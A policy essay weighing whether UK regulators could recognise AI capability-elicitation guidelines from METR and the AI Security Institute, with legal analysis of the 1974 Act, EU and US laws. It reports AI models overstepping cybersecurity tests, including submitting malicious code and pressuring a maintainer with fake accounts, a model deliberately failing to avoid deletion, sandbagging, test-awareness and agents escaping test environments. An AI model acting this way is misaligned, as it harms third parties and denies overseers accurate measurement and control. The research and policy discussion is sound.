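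Testing can also create risks. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how models acted against real people during the institute's cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model overstepped the test in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

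Rules for isolating such tests would control a risk even on the narrow reading. But during elicitation, testers have a reason to isolate the model less, because they want to see everything it can do. METR lists an accidentally over-restrictive sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, among the bugs that a tester should correct.

The broad reading is more convincing for the duty to assess risks than for the duty to reduce them. For the duty to reduce risks, a testing guideline would probably have to be part of a standard that also covers safeguards. Either way, the guideline has to be good enough to rely on.

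### The criteria one by one

HSE wrote its criteria with machinery, chemicals and buildings in mind, so not all of them fit elicitation guidelines. The last row of the table reflects HSE's aim of reaching consensus with the people concerned, which is separate from its criteria for content.

| HSE's test | METR's guidelines | AI Security Institute's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Takes account of risk and cost | Partly | Partly |
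| Feasible, with a known effect | Feasibility estimated, effect unproven | In use, effect unproven |
| Prefers control at source to procedures | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| States its scope | Yes | Partly |
| Clearly specified | Mostly | Partly |
| Agreed across the sector | No | No |

#### Risk and cost

In its companion protocol, METR tried to avoid being overly conservative and to keep the evaluation cheap compared with training a frontier model. METR hopes the evaluation would be a month's work for a small, experienced team that is already set up, so a new team would probably take longer. The institute takes account of risk by adjusting its effort to the kind of attacker it has in mind, but its description of the protocol gives no costs.

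Neither organisation makes the comparison that Edwards requires between the cost of further testing and its benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that a month of testing has missed. If the developer knew of the ability, it would add safeguards that prevent £10 million of harm. A second month of testing costs £1 million and would find the ability in half of the cases that the first month missed, so its benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × £10 million = £500,000. The second month costs twice its benefit, so the developer should do it if the threshold for gross disproportion is three times the benefit. If the chance of a missed dangerous ability is only 4%, the benefit falls to £200,000 and the developer can stop after the first month, because a second would cost five times its benefit.

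The chance of a miss therefore largely decides how much testing is enough, and neither document contains an estimate of it.

#### Feasibility and effect

METR offered its advice as guesses. It had not confirmed by experiment that spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs are distinct groups, or that they respond to further work as it expected. It also lists ways the procedure could give misleading results. The score will be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure, because the tester will not correct it, and too high if the tester treats a real failure as spurious.

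Researchers at the AI Security Institute use their own protocol, so it is feasible for them, but its effect is harder to judge. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Poor transfer is a serious problem for good practice, because a duty-holder who adopts a measure that worked elsewhere relies on it working in their own case too. The research that the institute cites shows that elicitation can greatly improve performance, but not that a team with the checklist finds more capabilities than a team without it.

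#### Control at source

HSE wants a practice to keep procedures to a minimum, but an elicitation guideline consists almost entirely of procedures. Applied literally, this criterion would count against every such guideline, which suggests that HSE did not mean it to apply to them.

The reasoning behind it is still useful, because people forget procedures or cut corners. The network tells evaluators not to look at the final questions while tuning a model. A developer could protect those questions more reliably by storing them where the tuning team cannot open them. A guideline with more safeguards like this would be closer to what HSE has in mind.

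#### Scope and specification

METR states clearly that its guidelines are mainly for autonomous abilities, but a claim of adequate elicitation is hardest to justify for those abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify such a claim when the danger is misuse by people. Testers can work with a version of the model that has no safety training and can fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access, so testers should find more than an attacker would. If the danger is that a model might cause harm on its own, testers have no human attacker to outdo and must get close to the limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify a claim to have done that.

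The institute wrote its protocol for its own researchers, who already know which projects it applies to. An outside tester would need more help deciding when it applies.

METR's procedure is specific enough for a third party to review, although the choices it leaves open can change a score by 20 points or more, as in the earlier example of 100 tasks. The institute's evolving norms are a weaker candidate, because HSE recognises an unwritten practice only if it is well defined and established.

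#### Agreement

METR's draft and the institute's internal protocol each came from a single organisation. The institute says people working on AI safety, security and capabilities must establish shared elicitation practices, which implies they had not yet done so. The international network's guidance has wider support, but the network calls it best practice and has not settled on a minimum for evaluators with small budgets.

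On these criteria, HSE would have good reason to reject both documents as they stand. METR's is specified more fully, and the institute has shown that its own can work in daily use. Experiments are needed to show whether the methods work, though more meetings might produce agreement.

### Do the methods find hidden abilities?

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. They usually use a password-locked model, which they have trained to perform badly on purpose (sandbag) unless it is given a password. Its score with the password shows what it can do. If it scores 80% with the password and 30% without, the gap is 50 points. An elicitation method that raises the score without the password to 70% has recovered 40 of those points, or 80% of the gap.

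#### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher design of their own, which used circuit-breaking to disrupt the internal activity behind the hidden ability.

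On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden abilities of both designs, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the tougher design. Combining methods also appeared to help. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

This supports METR's instruction to do at least basic fine-tuning, but gives less support to guidance that concentrates on prompts and settings. A tester who used only prompts would have found the hidden ability in the multiple-choice test but missed it in the programming test. Outside evaluators who cannot retrain a company's model would have the same problem, however carefully they followed the rest of the guidance.

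#### A second look at steering

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King overturned part of that verdict in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Earlier steering had pushed the model's internal activity by a fixed amount in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues instead measured the activity's value when the model answers honestly, and set the activity to that value.

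On eleven password-locked models, their method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, matching fine-tuning without retraining the model. On three of the models Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It also revealed hidden programming ability in three coding models, but worked less reliably on a general-purpose one.

They also found why weaker steering had failed. In one model, accuracy hardly changed until the internal value had moved most of the way towards its honest setting, then jumped, with the midpoint of the jump at about 61% of the distance. A tester who moved the value only a third of the way would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden capability.

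The method is harder to use in real tests because it needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. The researchers could get these because they knew the password, but a tester with a new model may not know what would make it do its best. The tester may at least be able to use harmless questions, since a setting that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also revealed hazardous knowledge. But a setting for models prompted to sandbag did not work on models trained to do so. The method also failed against circuit-breaking.

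*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), from November, still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method, and a strong one that needs only a few correct demonstrations. These are easy to supply for exam questions but may be much harder to supply for a dangerous task that few people know how to do.

These experiments show that some methods can recover abilities that researchers have hidden in fairly small models. A developer cannot use the results to estimate how likely its own test is to miss something, because nobody knows the full abilities of a new frontier model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". By HSE's criteria, there is now decent evidence for including fine-tuning in a guideline, but not for any figure on how much risk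 remains afterwards.

### How much computing is enough?

A tester can also miss an ability by stopping the model too soon. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the AI Security Institute gave models much larger computing budgets than usual. It measured the budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. On about 8% of the institute's own short cybersecurity tasks, models succeeded only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

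The institute also estimated time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it has an 80% chance of completing.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once its model can do tasks that take a person eight hours. At the current frontier, a test with the smaller budget would suggest that the safeguards are unnecessary, and a test with the larger one would trigger them, even if the testers used the same prompts, tools and tasks both times.

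More computing does not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a flat result means either that the model has reached its limit or that the design of the test is limiting its score.

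METR's older rule, to spend at least twice what a person would cost, handles this better than a fixed budget because the budget grows with the length of the task. At $50 an hour, a 20-hour exercise gets at least $2,000. If a million tokens cost $10, the 30 million tokens the institute found necessary would cost only $300. The rule may set too low a minimum for longer tasks. The institute estimates that tasks taking a person a week require billions of tokens. At the same price, one billion would cost $10,000, but METR's minimum for a 40-hour week would be $4,000.

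The institute is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still solve harder tasks when given more computing. This could give a guideline a rule for when to stop that is based on measurement, which the published guidelines lack. The institute also hopes to use runs that need less computing to predict the results of runs that need more, which would make such a rule easier to apply.

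### What if the model suspects a test?

In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how much it can do, so the figure does not apply directly to capability tests. But capability tests may be just as easy to recognise, since few ordinary users ask a model to break into a practice network.

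Considering the possibility of a test is also different from acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic measure that comes closer to behaviour. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, and that Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the test results are too reassuring or too alarming.

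Reading transcripts may not reveal the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If both figures apply to the same set of tests, the model disclosed its awareness in only about 3 of every 100 tests it recognised. IAPS also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

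#### A gap in METR's classification

METR's 2024 guidelines separate real failures from spurious ones, but they could misclassify a failure that is deliberate. Suppose a model gives a plausible but wrong answer to a difficult chemistry question because it suspects it is being tested. One sign of a spurious failure in the guidelines is a mistake that an attentive person without specialist knowledge can spot. Such a person would not spot this one, so the tester would probably record a real failure and leave it in the score, which would then understate what the model can do.

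METR anticipated part of the problem. Basic fine-tuning may bring out an ability that a model is withholding, and METR's optional check with a password-locked model can show whether the procedure is good enough to do so. A guideline written now should arguably require that check and add one using a model that sandbags when it notices signs that it is being tested.

Le and colleagues built a small model of this kind. It answered 85% of questions correctly when there were no signs of a test and 4% when there were, even though the wording of those signs was new to it. Their steering method recovered about 99% of the difference. This is encouraging, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and the researchers knew how to switch off the sandbagging.

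The newest guidance does not solve the problem either. The international network asks evaluators to report any evaluation awareness that a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results, but it treats measuring unexpressed awareness as an open line of research. Developers face the same uncertainty. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it acknowledges that those capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

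The older advice to separate practice questions from final ones and to record failed attempts is still sound. Evaluation awareness mainly makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, which is the conclusion a developer would most like to present to a regulator.

### Should a regulator recognise a guideline early?

#### The case for a minimum now

Without a recognised minimum, a developer can try one prompt, get a low score and report that its model is harmless. A regulator could rule that out by requiring separate practice questions, an explanation of every failure, and fine-tuning where the tester has access. It could require all three before the harder scientific questions are settled. Inspectors would then not have to argue each case of weak testing from scratch.

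Developers that now do more than the minimum might cut back to it. HSE can accept this in a workshop because a firm that moves from best practice to good practice still keeps its risks ALARP. Nobody has shown that a minimum level of elicitation would do the same for AI risks. A regulator could reduce the danger by stating that the minimum is only a starting point, as ONR does in novel circumstances. The regulator would also need access to the transcripts, because without them it could identify weak tests only if developers described them openly.

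Recognition would also make results easier to compare. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it explains how those abilities were elicited. It cites work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. If every developer chooses its own methods and budget, a regulator cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or was tested less thoroughly.

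Identical prompts can also be unfair, so the network's solution is to score all answers in the same way but let the method of producing them vary with the purpose of the test. For dangerous abilities, a regulator could ask each developer to find its model's best performance and report results at several agreed compute budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting how ability changes with compute for much the same reason.

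#### The case for waiting

Recognising methods as good practice could lock in ones that soon look wrong. A regulator that relied on *The Elicitation Game* in 2025 might have told testers that steering was not worth trying, but a year later Le and colleagues showed that a different form of it works well on some models. The institute's earlier estimates of time horizons used 2.5 million tokens per task. If a regulator had made that budget the standard, developers could have complied while missing most of what their newest models could do.

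Recognition should cover only what is likely to last, such as keeping final questions separate and testing whether more effort still improves the score. The advice to fine-tune still holds after the newer work on steering, so not every technique goes out of date quickly. Some developers already expect to revise their methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to monitor changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

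Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A tester can write an explanation for every failed run without trying hard to fix any of them, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to object. Requiring detailed records would not necessarily make such a tester try harder. METR suggests having another team try to beat the result, which is a better check because it tests the outcome. This would be expensive to do every time, but a regulator could ask for it on a sample of evaluations, without telling the developer in advance which ones.

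The most serious objection is that the guidelines could give false assurance. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluations should not create a "false sense of security". They want developers to list the assumptions behind a safety claim, including adequate elicitation, and justify them to outside experts. They think a developer that cannot do this should not use the evaluation to argue that its model is safe. Official recognition of the guidelines could add to the false sense of security by lending authority to a result whose assumptions nobody has justified, as the guidance on cladding did before Grenfell.

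A sound guideline can also be applied too late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

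Supporters of early recognition can rightly reply that developers will make safety claims from their tests anyway, and that better tests would make those claims less misleading. But that does not justify letting a developer rely on a low score merely because it followed the guideline. The developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

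A regulator could write that difference into the terms of recognition. If a model scored high, and a check showed that it had not cheated or memorised the answers, the regulator would have a strong reason to require safeguards. A low score would show only that the developer had met the minimum for testing, and the developer would still have to explain why a further safeguard was not reasonably practicable. HSE's wording permits this, because it allows good practice to demonstrate only part of the weighing of risk against sacrifice. On present evidence, a short list of minimum steps is ready for recognition on those terms, but neither METR's guidelines nor the institute's protocol is ready to replace that weighing.

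## Who could give elicitation guidelines that status, and under which laws?

A regulator can recognise a guideline as good practice only if the law already imposes a duty that the guideline helps people to meet. In Britain, the 1974 Act is the obvious source of such a duty. It applies to employers of every kind, so an AI developer in London must keep its own staff safe. It is much less clear whether the Act also requires the developer to test its models thoroughly to protect other people.

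### Does the 1974 Act cover a developer's tests?

#### Risks to the public

Suppose a London developer tests a new model with a few simple prompts, decides it cannot help anyone make poison gas, and releases it. Testing with a better scaffold would have shown that it can. A criminal then uses the model to make the gas and injures people at a railway station. Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* would apply if the way the developer conducted its undertaking had exposed those people to risk.

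The courts have read section 3 broadly. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that, in a 1993 case against the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors need not show that anyone was actually in danger. The Court of Appeal went further in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009). A nine-year-old boy had reached through a gap beside some electric gates and pressed the exit button, and the opening gates crushed him. EGS had installed the electrical parts, but its director said he had no part in the change to the pillar that left the gap. An industry witness accepted that putting the button there was common practice, and no standard prohibited it. The trial judge had ruled that EGS had no case to answer.

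The Court of Appeal disagreed and let the prosecution continue. Prosecutors had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, not that it was foreseeable or that EGS had caused the accident. EGS would then have to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Dyson, who gave the judgment, put great weight on an official code in Baker two years later. The two decisions are compatible because good practice can support a defence without preventing a prosecution. If section 3 covers the London developer, the developer could not end the case just by showing that its competitors used the same simple prompts.

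Unlike the boy's death, however, the poisoning involves a crime by someone else. The Manchester Arena Inquiry dealt with that problem after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert in May 2017. It held the arena's operator, SMG, responsible for the safety of people at events and in the adjoining public area where the bomb went off. SMG argued that other arenas did not employ their own counter-terrorism experts either. The Inquiry replied that for such a large company with such an unusual site, standard industry practice was "not an answer". SMG found expert consultants within three weeks of the attack, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

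This supports the argument that a business may have to guard against other people's crimes, but an inquiry does not decide criminal liability. SMG also controlled the building, whereas a developer may know little about its users, and nothing if it lets people download the model.

The 1974 Act protects health and safety, so the kind of harm matters too. Section 53 defines personal injury to include any impairment of a person's physical or mental condition. The Act would probably not cover a model that helps attackers empty bank accounts, but it might cover one that helps them shut down a hospital. A guideline on testing for cyberattack skills would therefore be only partly relevant to the Act.

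No court appears to have decided whether section 3 covers the release of a general AI model that criminals then misuse. Even if it does, HSE might not enforce it. HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* calls the section's scope very broad and gives priority to areas such as construction and major hazards, and less priority to risks that other regulators cover. HSE's *Priorities for enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2003, revised 2015) adds that HSE will not ordinarily investigate the safety of consumer goods if consumer law provides an adequate penalty. This policy goes back to a minister's letter of 1975, which said that the safety of products sold to the public was not HSE's responsibility.

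HSE does allow exceptions if the risk is high or justice requires an investigation. To decide who should lead, it asks which authority has the necessary powers and which knows most about the risk. For a dangerous AI model, those would be different bodies, since HSE has the powers but the AI Security Institute knows most about the risk.

#### Equipment for work

Section 6 is a closer match because it requires testing. It applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when someone uses it at work, and do the testing needed to ensure this. They must also give customers adequate information, and update that information if a serious risk is discovered.

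Designers and manufacturers must also do "any necessary research with a view to the discovery" of risks, and eliminate or minimise those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to elicit a model's capabilities. "Reasonably practicable" seems to qualify only the duty to eliminate or minimise risks. The research to discover them is limited to what is "necessary", which a guideline could help define.

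The government said in an answer given before September 2022 that section 6 covers AI and machine learning software but does not set out any particular testing regime (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). Designers and suppliers have to develop tests sufficient to show that their product is safe. This leaves a gap that a recognised guideline could fill.

The answer is the government's opinion, though, and a court might disagree. An article for use at work is "plant" designed for people to use at work, "whether exclusively or not", or a component of such plant. This qualification helps to include a general model that people use both in the office and at home. But *General interpretation of Part I* defines plant as including machinery, equipment or appliances, and does not mention software. It also limits "supply" to sale, lease, hire and hire-purchase,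 terms that don't fit a monthly chatbot subscription well, and fit a free download even less. Designers owe their duties whether or not they supply anything, so the narrow definition of supply matters less to the company that made the model.

*UK law on design and supply of products for use at work*, from Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, explains that section 6 applies where no more specific product safety law does. The machinery regulations may therefore come first for an AI system built into a machine.

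Section 6 also has a narrower purpose than most elicitation guidelines. If a factory uses a model to control a crane, the designer needs to know how often the model will make a dangerous mistake in ordinary use. METR's guidelines are about the most a model can do after someone has worked hard to improve it. These concerns overlap if the model is an agent that might do something its operator never intended, but a code for section 6 would need much more guidance on reliability.

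Under section 6(6) of the Act, a company does not have to repeat tests that somebody else has done, as far as it is reasonable to rely on their results. A firm that builds a crane controller around another company's model could therefore use the developer's results. If HSE recognised a guideline, the firm could ask whether the developer had followed it, which would be easier than judging the tests from scratch.

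A guideline could also make prosecution easier. In a passage the Court of Appeal quoted in the EGS case, the House of Lords said that prosecutors using section 6 must identify exactly how the defendant broke it. Accusing a developer of skipping a recognised step, such as investigating failed runs, is more precise than accusing it of not testing enough.

#### Developers abroad

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Under section 84 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an Order in Council can extend the Act to people and work outside Great Britain. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (Application outside Great Britain)* (2013) does this mainly for offshore sites, such as oil and gas installations, wells, pipelines and wind farms. Its list of subjects does not appear to cover an AI laboratory in California.

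The law could also reach foreign testing through importers. Section 6 normally limits people's duties to matters within their control, but an importer cannot use that limit as an excuse for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did. A British company that imported an AI product might therefore be responsible for poor testing in San Francisco. This would work best for a physical product such as a robot. If British customers connect to a model on an American server, it is hard to identify an importer.

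### What HSE and the AI Security Institute do now

HSE set out its approach to AI in *AI and HSE's regulatory remit*, which dates from January 2026 according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). HSE regulates uses of AI that affect health and safety in the workplaces it covers, and the use of AI in designing, making and supplying workplace machinery and other products. Anyone using AI in a way that affects workplace safety must assess the risk, including from cyberattacks, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable.

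According to the same statement, HSE wants to reach a point, "as benchmarks develop", where AI risk is no longer novel and people manage it like any other risk. HSE is helping to write international standards and plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. It already works with the AI Security Institute, which supported its study of AI in process safety at major hazard sites.

According to draft minutes (HSE, 2026), HSE's board heard on 27 January that inspectors were alert to duty-holders' use of AI, and that the law requires duty-holders to manage the risks it creates in their workplaces. The board also received a review of HSE's own scientific work on AI that praised the scientists' expertise. Neither the minutes nor the statement covers how a developer should test a frontier model before release. HSE has accepted responsibility for regulating a chemical plant that installs an AI system,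 but has not claimed to regulate the company that trained the underlying model.

The AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises the government, but it is not a regulator. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fine it for poor testing or stop a release. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in Britain's protection. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while proceeding carefully as calls for regulation grow.

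Developers might treat a test by the institute as official approval, and the Manchester Arena attack shows why this would be dangerous. A police counter-terrorism adviser had given the arena's CCTV the top score of three out of three, although the system had a blind spot. He relied on what SMG, the arena's operator, told him and had no duty to check it. The Manchester Arena Inquiry accepted that he had encouraged SMG to carry on as it was, but found that his advice was never an audit and that SMG remained responsible. The institute would be in a similar position if it saw only the model versions and documents that a developer chose to share.

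The Institute of Licensing's *Manchester Arena Enquiry Report* (2021) records that the Inquiry also found that voluntary advice could not protect the public properly without a specific duty to identify and reduce the risk of terrorism. Parliament created such a duty for many public venues in the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025. There would have been little need for it if the general duties in the 1974 Act had been thought sufficient.

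### A new law in Britain?

Britain has no general AI law, and the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for legislation, did not include a standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports no mention of further AI regulation among the 37 bills. One bill would let businesses test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

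The government's position shifted in the autumn. On 12 October, it announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that these included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Days later, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

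Such a power would solve the problem of access and, at least on paper, the problem of foreign developers. It would not by itself require developers to test their own models well. A guideline could still govern how officials test models, but it would become a benchmark for developers only if the law also required them to assess or reduce the risk.

Ministers may find that harder to agree on. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The first gap on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list was a definition of the harms and the acceptable level of risk. The list also included independent verification of safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop. HSE has had equivalents of all these for chemical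 plants for decades, and its recognition of good practice depends on them.

### Laws elsewhere that refer to outside practice

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Signatories must use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers. Possible techniques include fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds, and more computing power. Elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could achieve and how people are likely to use the model.

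The code's vocabulary differs from HSE's. The code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Signatories' elicitation has to meet this higher standard.

If every large developer adopted the international network's guidance on testing, HSE could accept it as good practice. Under the EU code, it would be best practice, and a signatory might also have to use a newer technique, such as Le and colleagues' steering method. The EU's approach keeps up with research better than HSE's, but a developer cannot be sure in advance what will be enough, and no published guideline can stay at the forefront for long.

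Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. According to the code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. A British firm that departs from an ACOP is in a similar position, except that the British rule applies in criminal trials. Following a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than following the code or an ACOP, because the company is then presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

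#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or name any document, and it requires developers to describe their approach rather than adopt a particular practice. However, developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not.

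A developer that promised in its framework to follow METR's guidelines would therefore make them legally enforceable against itself. A cautious lawyer might advise it to promise something vaguer. This is less of a problem under HSE's system, because an employer cannot escape a recognised standard by leaving it out of its own policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors who check only whether a developer kept its own promises could approve a weak testing programme as long as the developer followed it. To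 judge whether the testing was adequate, they would also need a benchmark, and published elicitation guidelines are the obvious source.

| Law | How a guideline could matter | Main difference from an ALARP duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | As evidence of state-of-the-art elicitation | Signatories judge risks against acceptance criteria they set themselves, with no gross disproportion test |
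| California's SB 53 | As an industry-consensus practice in the developer's framework | The developer must publish and follow its framework, not reduce risk to a set level |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Also mainly about disclosure, with faster reporting of incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As a yardstick for auditors | An auditor checks the developer every year, but no one has to weigh risk against sacrifice |

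None of these laws requires the developer to prove that a further measure would have been grossly disproportionate. A guideline could gain recognition under any of them without anyone deciding that following it makes the risk ALARP. British regulators could still use that recognition as evidence that a practice is feasible and widely accepted.

### Five routes to recognition

A guideline could gain standing in Britain in several ways, each of which would need something that does not yet exist.

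| Route | Who would act | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code | HSE, with a minister's consent | A duty that clearly covers the testing |
| Regulator's guidance | HSE, or a new AI regulator | Technical expertise and a decision to cover developers |
| Formal standard | BSI or an international standards body | Agreement on a minimum amount of testing |
| Sector agreement | Developers and evaluators, with a regulator's endorsement | Consensus, and a regulator able to judge it |
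| Adoption after an incident | A regulator, with industry | Powers over the companies and a reliable account of what went wrong |

The document's form would not prevent its approval as an ACOP, because the *General interpretation of Part I* counts any written practical guidance, including standards and specifications, as a code of practice. HSE can approve codes on the general duties in sections 2 to 7, so it could in theory approve one now on testing under section 6. That code would cover AI products for use at work. A code on the misuse of general models would rest on an untested reading of section 3, so a defendant could challenge it.

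HSE's planned guidance is the quickest of these routes for workplace AI. HSE could use it to tell factory operators what to ask their suppliers about capability tests, and refer them to a published guideline for the details. That would give the guideline a little official standing but would not set requirements for developers.

A formal standard would take longer, but developers could use it in several countries. If, like IEC 61511, it did not set a minimum, a regulator would have to add one.

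A sector agreement is likely to matter sooner in California than in Britain, because SB 53 refers directly to industry consensus. In Britain, HSE would still have to judge the practice for itself, and developers might agree most easily on whatever costs them least.

Adoption after an incident has the best precedent, in the fuel-storage guidance that followed the Buncefield explosion. There have been warnings in AI too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentions agents that have escaped from test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. But the Buncefield regulators already had powers over the depots, and a British AI regulator would need similar powers before an incident to act as quickly afterwards. It would also need to know whether poor elicitation had contributed, because better capability tests would do little to prevent accidents caused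 by weak security.

### Who should write the benchmark?

Developers know their models best. They can retrain the models, remove the models' safeguards and pay for very long tests, and they learn first when an old technique stops working. They also gain most from a lenient standard. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer £1 million and delays a product that earns £20 million a month. Even a developer that cares about safety then has a strong reason to argue that the month is unnecessary. Large developers might also favour expensive requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford.

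Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to want a low score, and one of them, METR, has already written the most detailed procedure. But they depend on developers for access to models, so an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not get the next model early, and may lose a customer if developers pay it directly. Evaluators also get more work from a standard that requires more outside testing. Whoever writes the guideline should therefore disclose who funds them and what access they had, and developers should not be able to choose the evaluator for a required test.

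State institutes can see several companies' models and do not need to sell anything. However, an institute has a reason to avoid upsetting a developer that can withdraw its cooperation, and the institute's ministers may want the same company to build a data centre in their country. Statutory access would remove the first pressure but not the second. Researchers also move between institutes and developers, bringing useful knowledge but perhaps also their former employer's view of the problem.

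Funding is easier to fix. HSE already charges some of the businesses it regulates for its time, and in January its board approved new hourly rates and welcomed the aim of recovering the full cost, according to HSE. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way and pay the evaluators itself, so that developers would bear the cost without choosing who tested them. It would have to set realistic charges, because HSE's board also heard about shortfalls in the fees for work on major chemical hazards.

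The Buncefield groups, which brought together industry, unions and regulators, could be a model for combining these kinds of knowledge. An AI group could include developers, independent evaluators and the AI Security Institute, and a different body could decide whether to recognise the group's guideline. The institute would be a poor choice to make that decision if it had also written the guideline and used it in its own tests, because it would be judging its own work.

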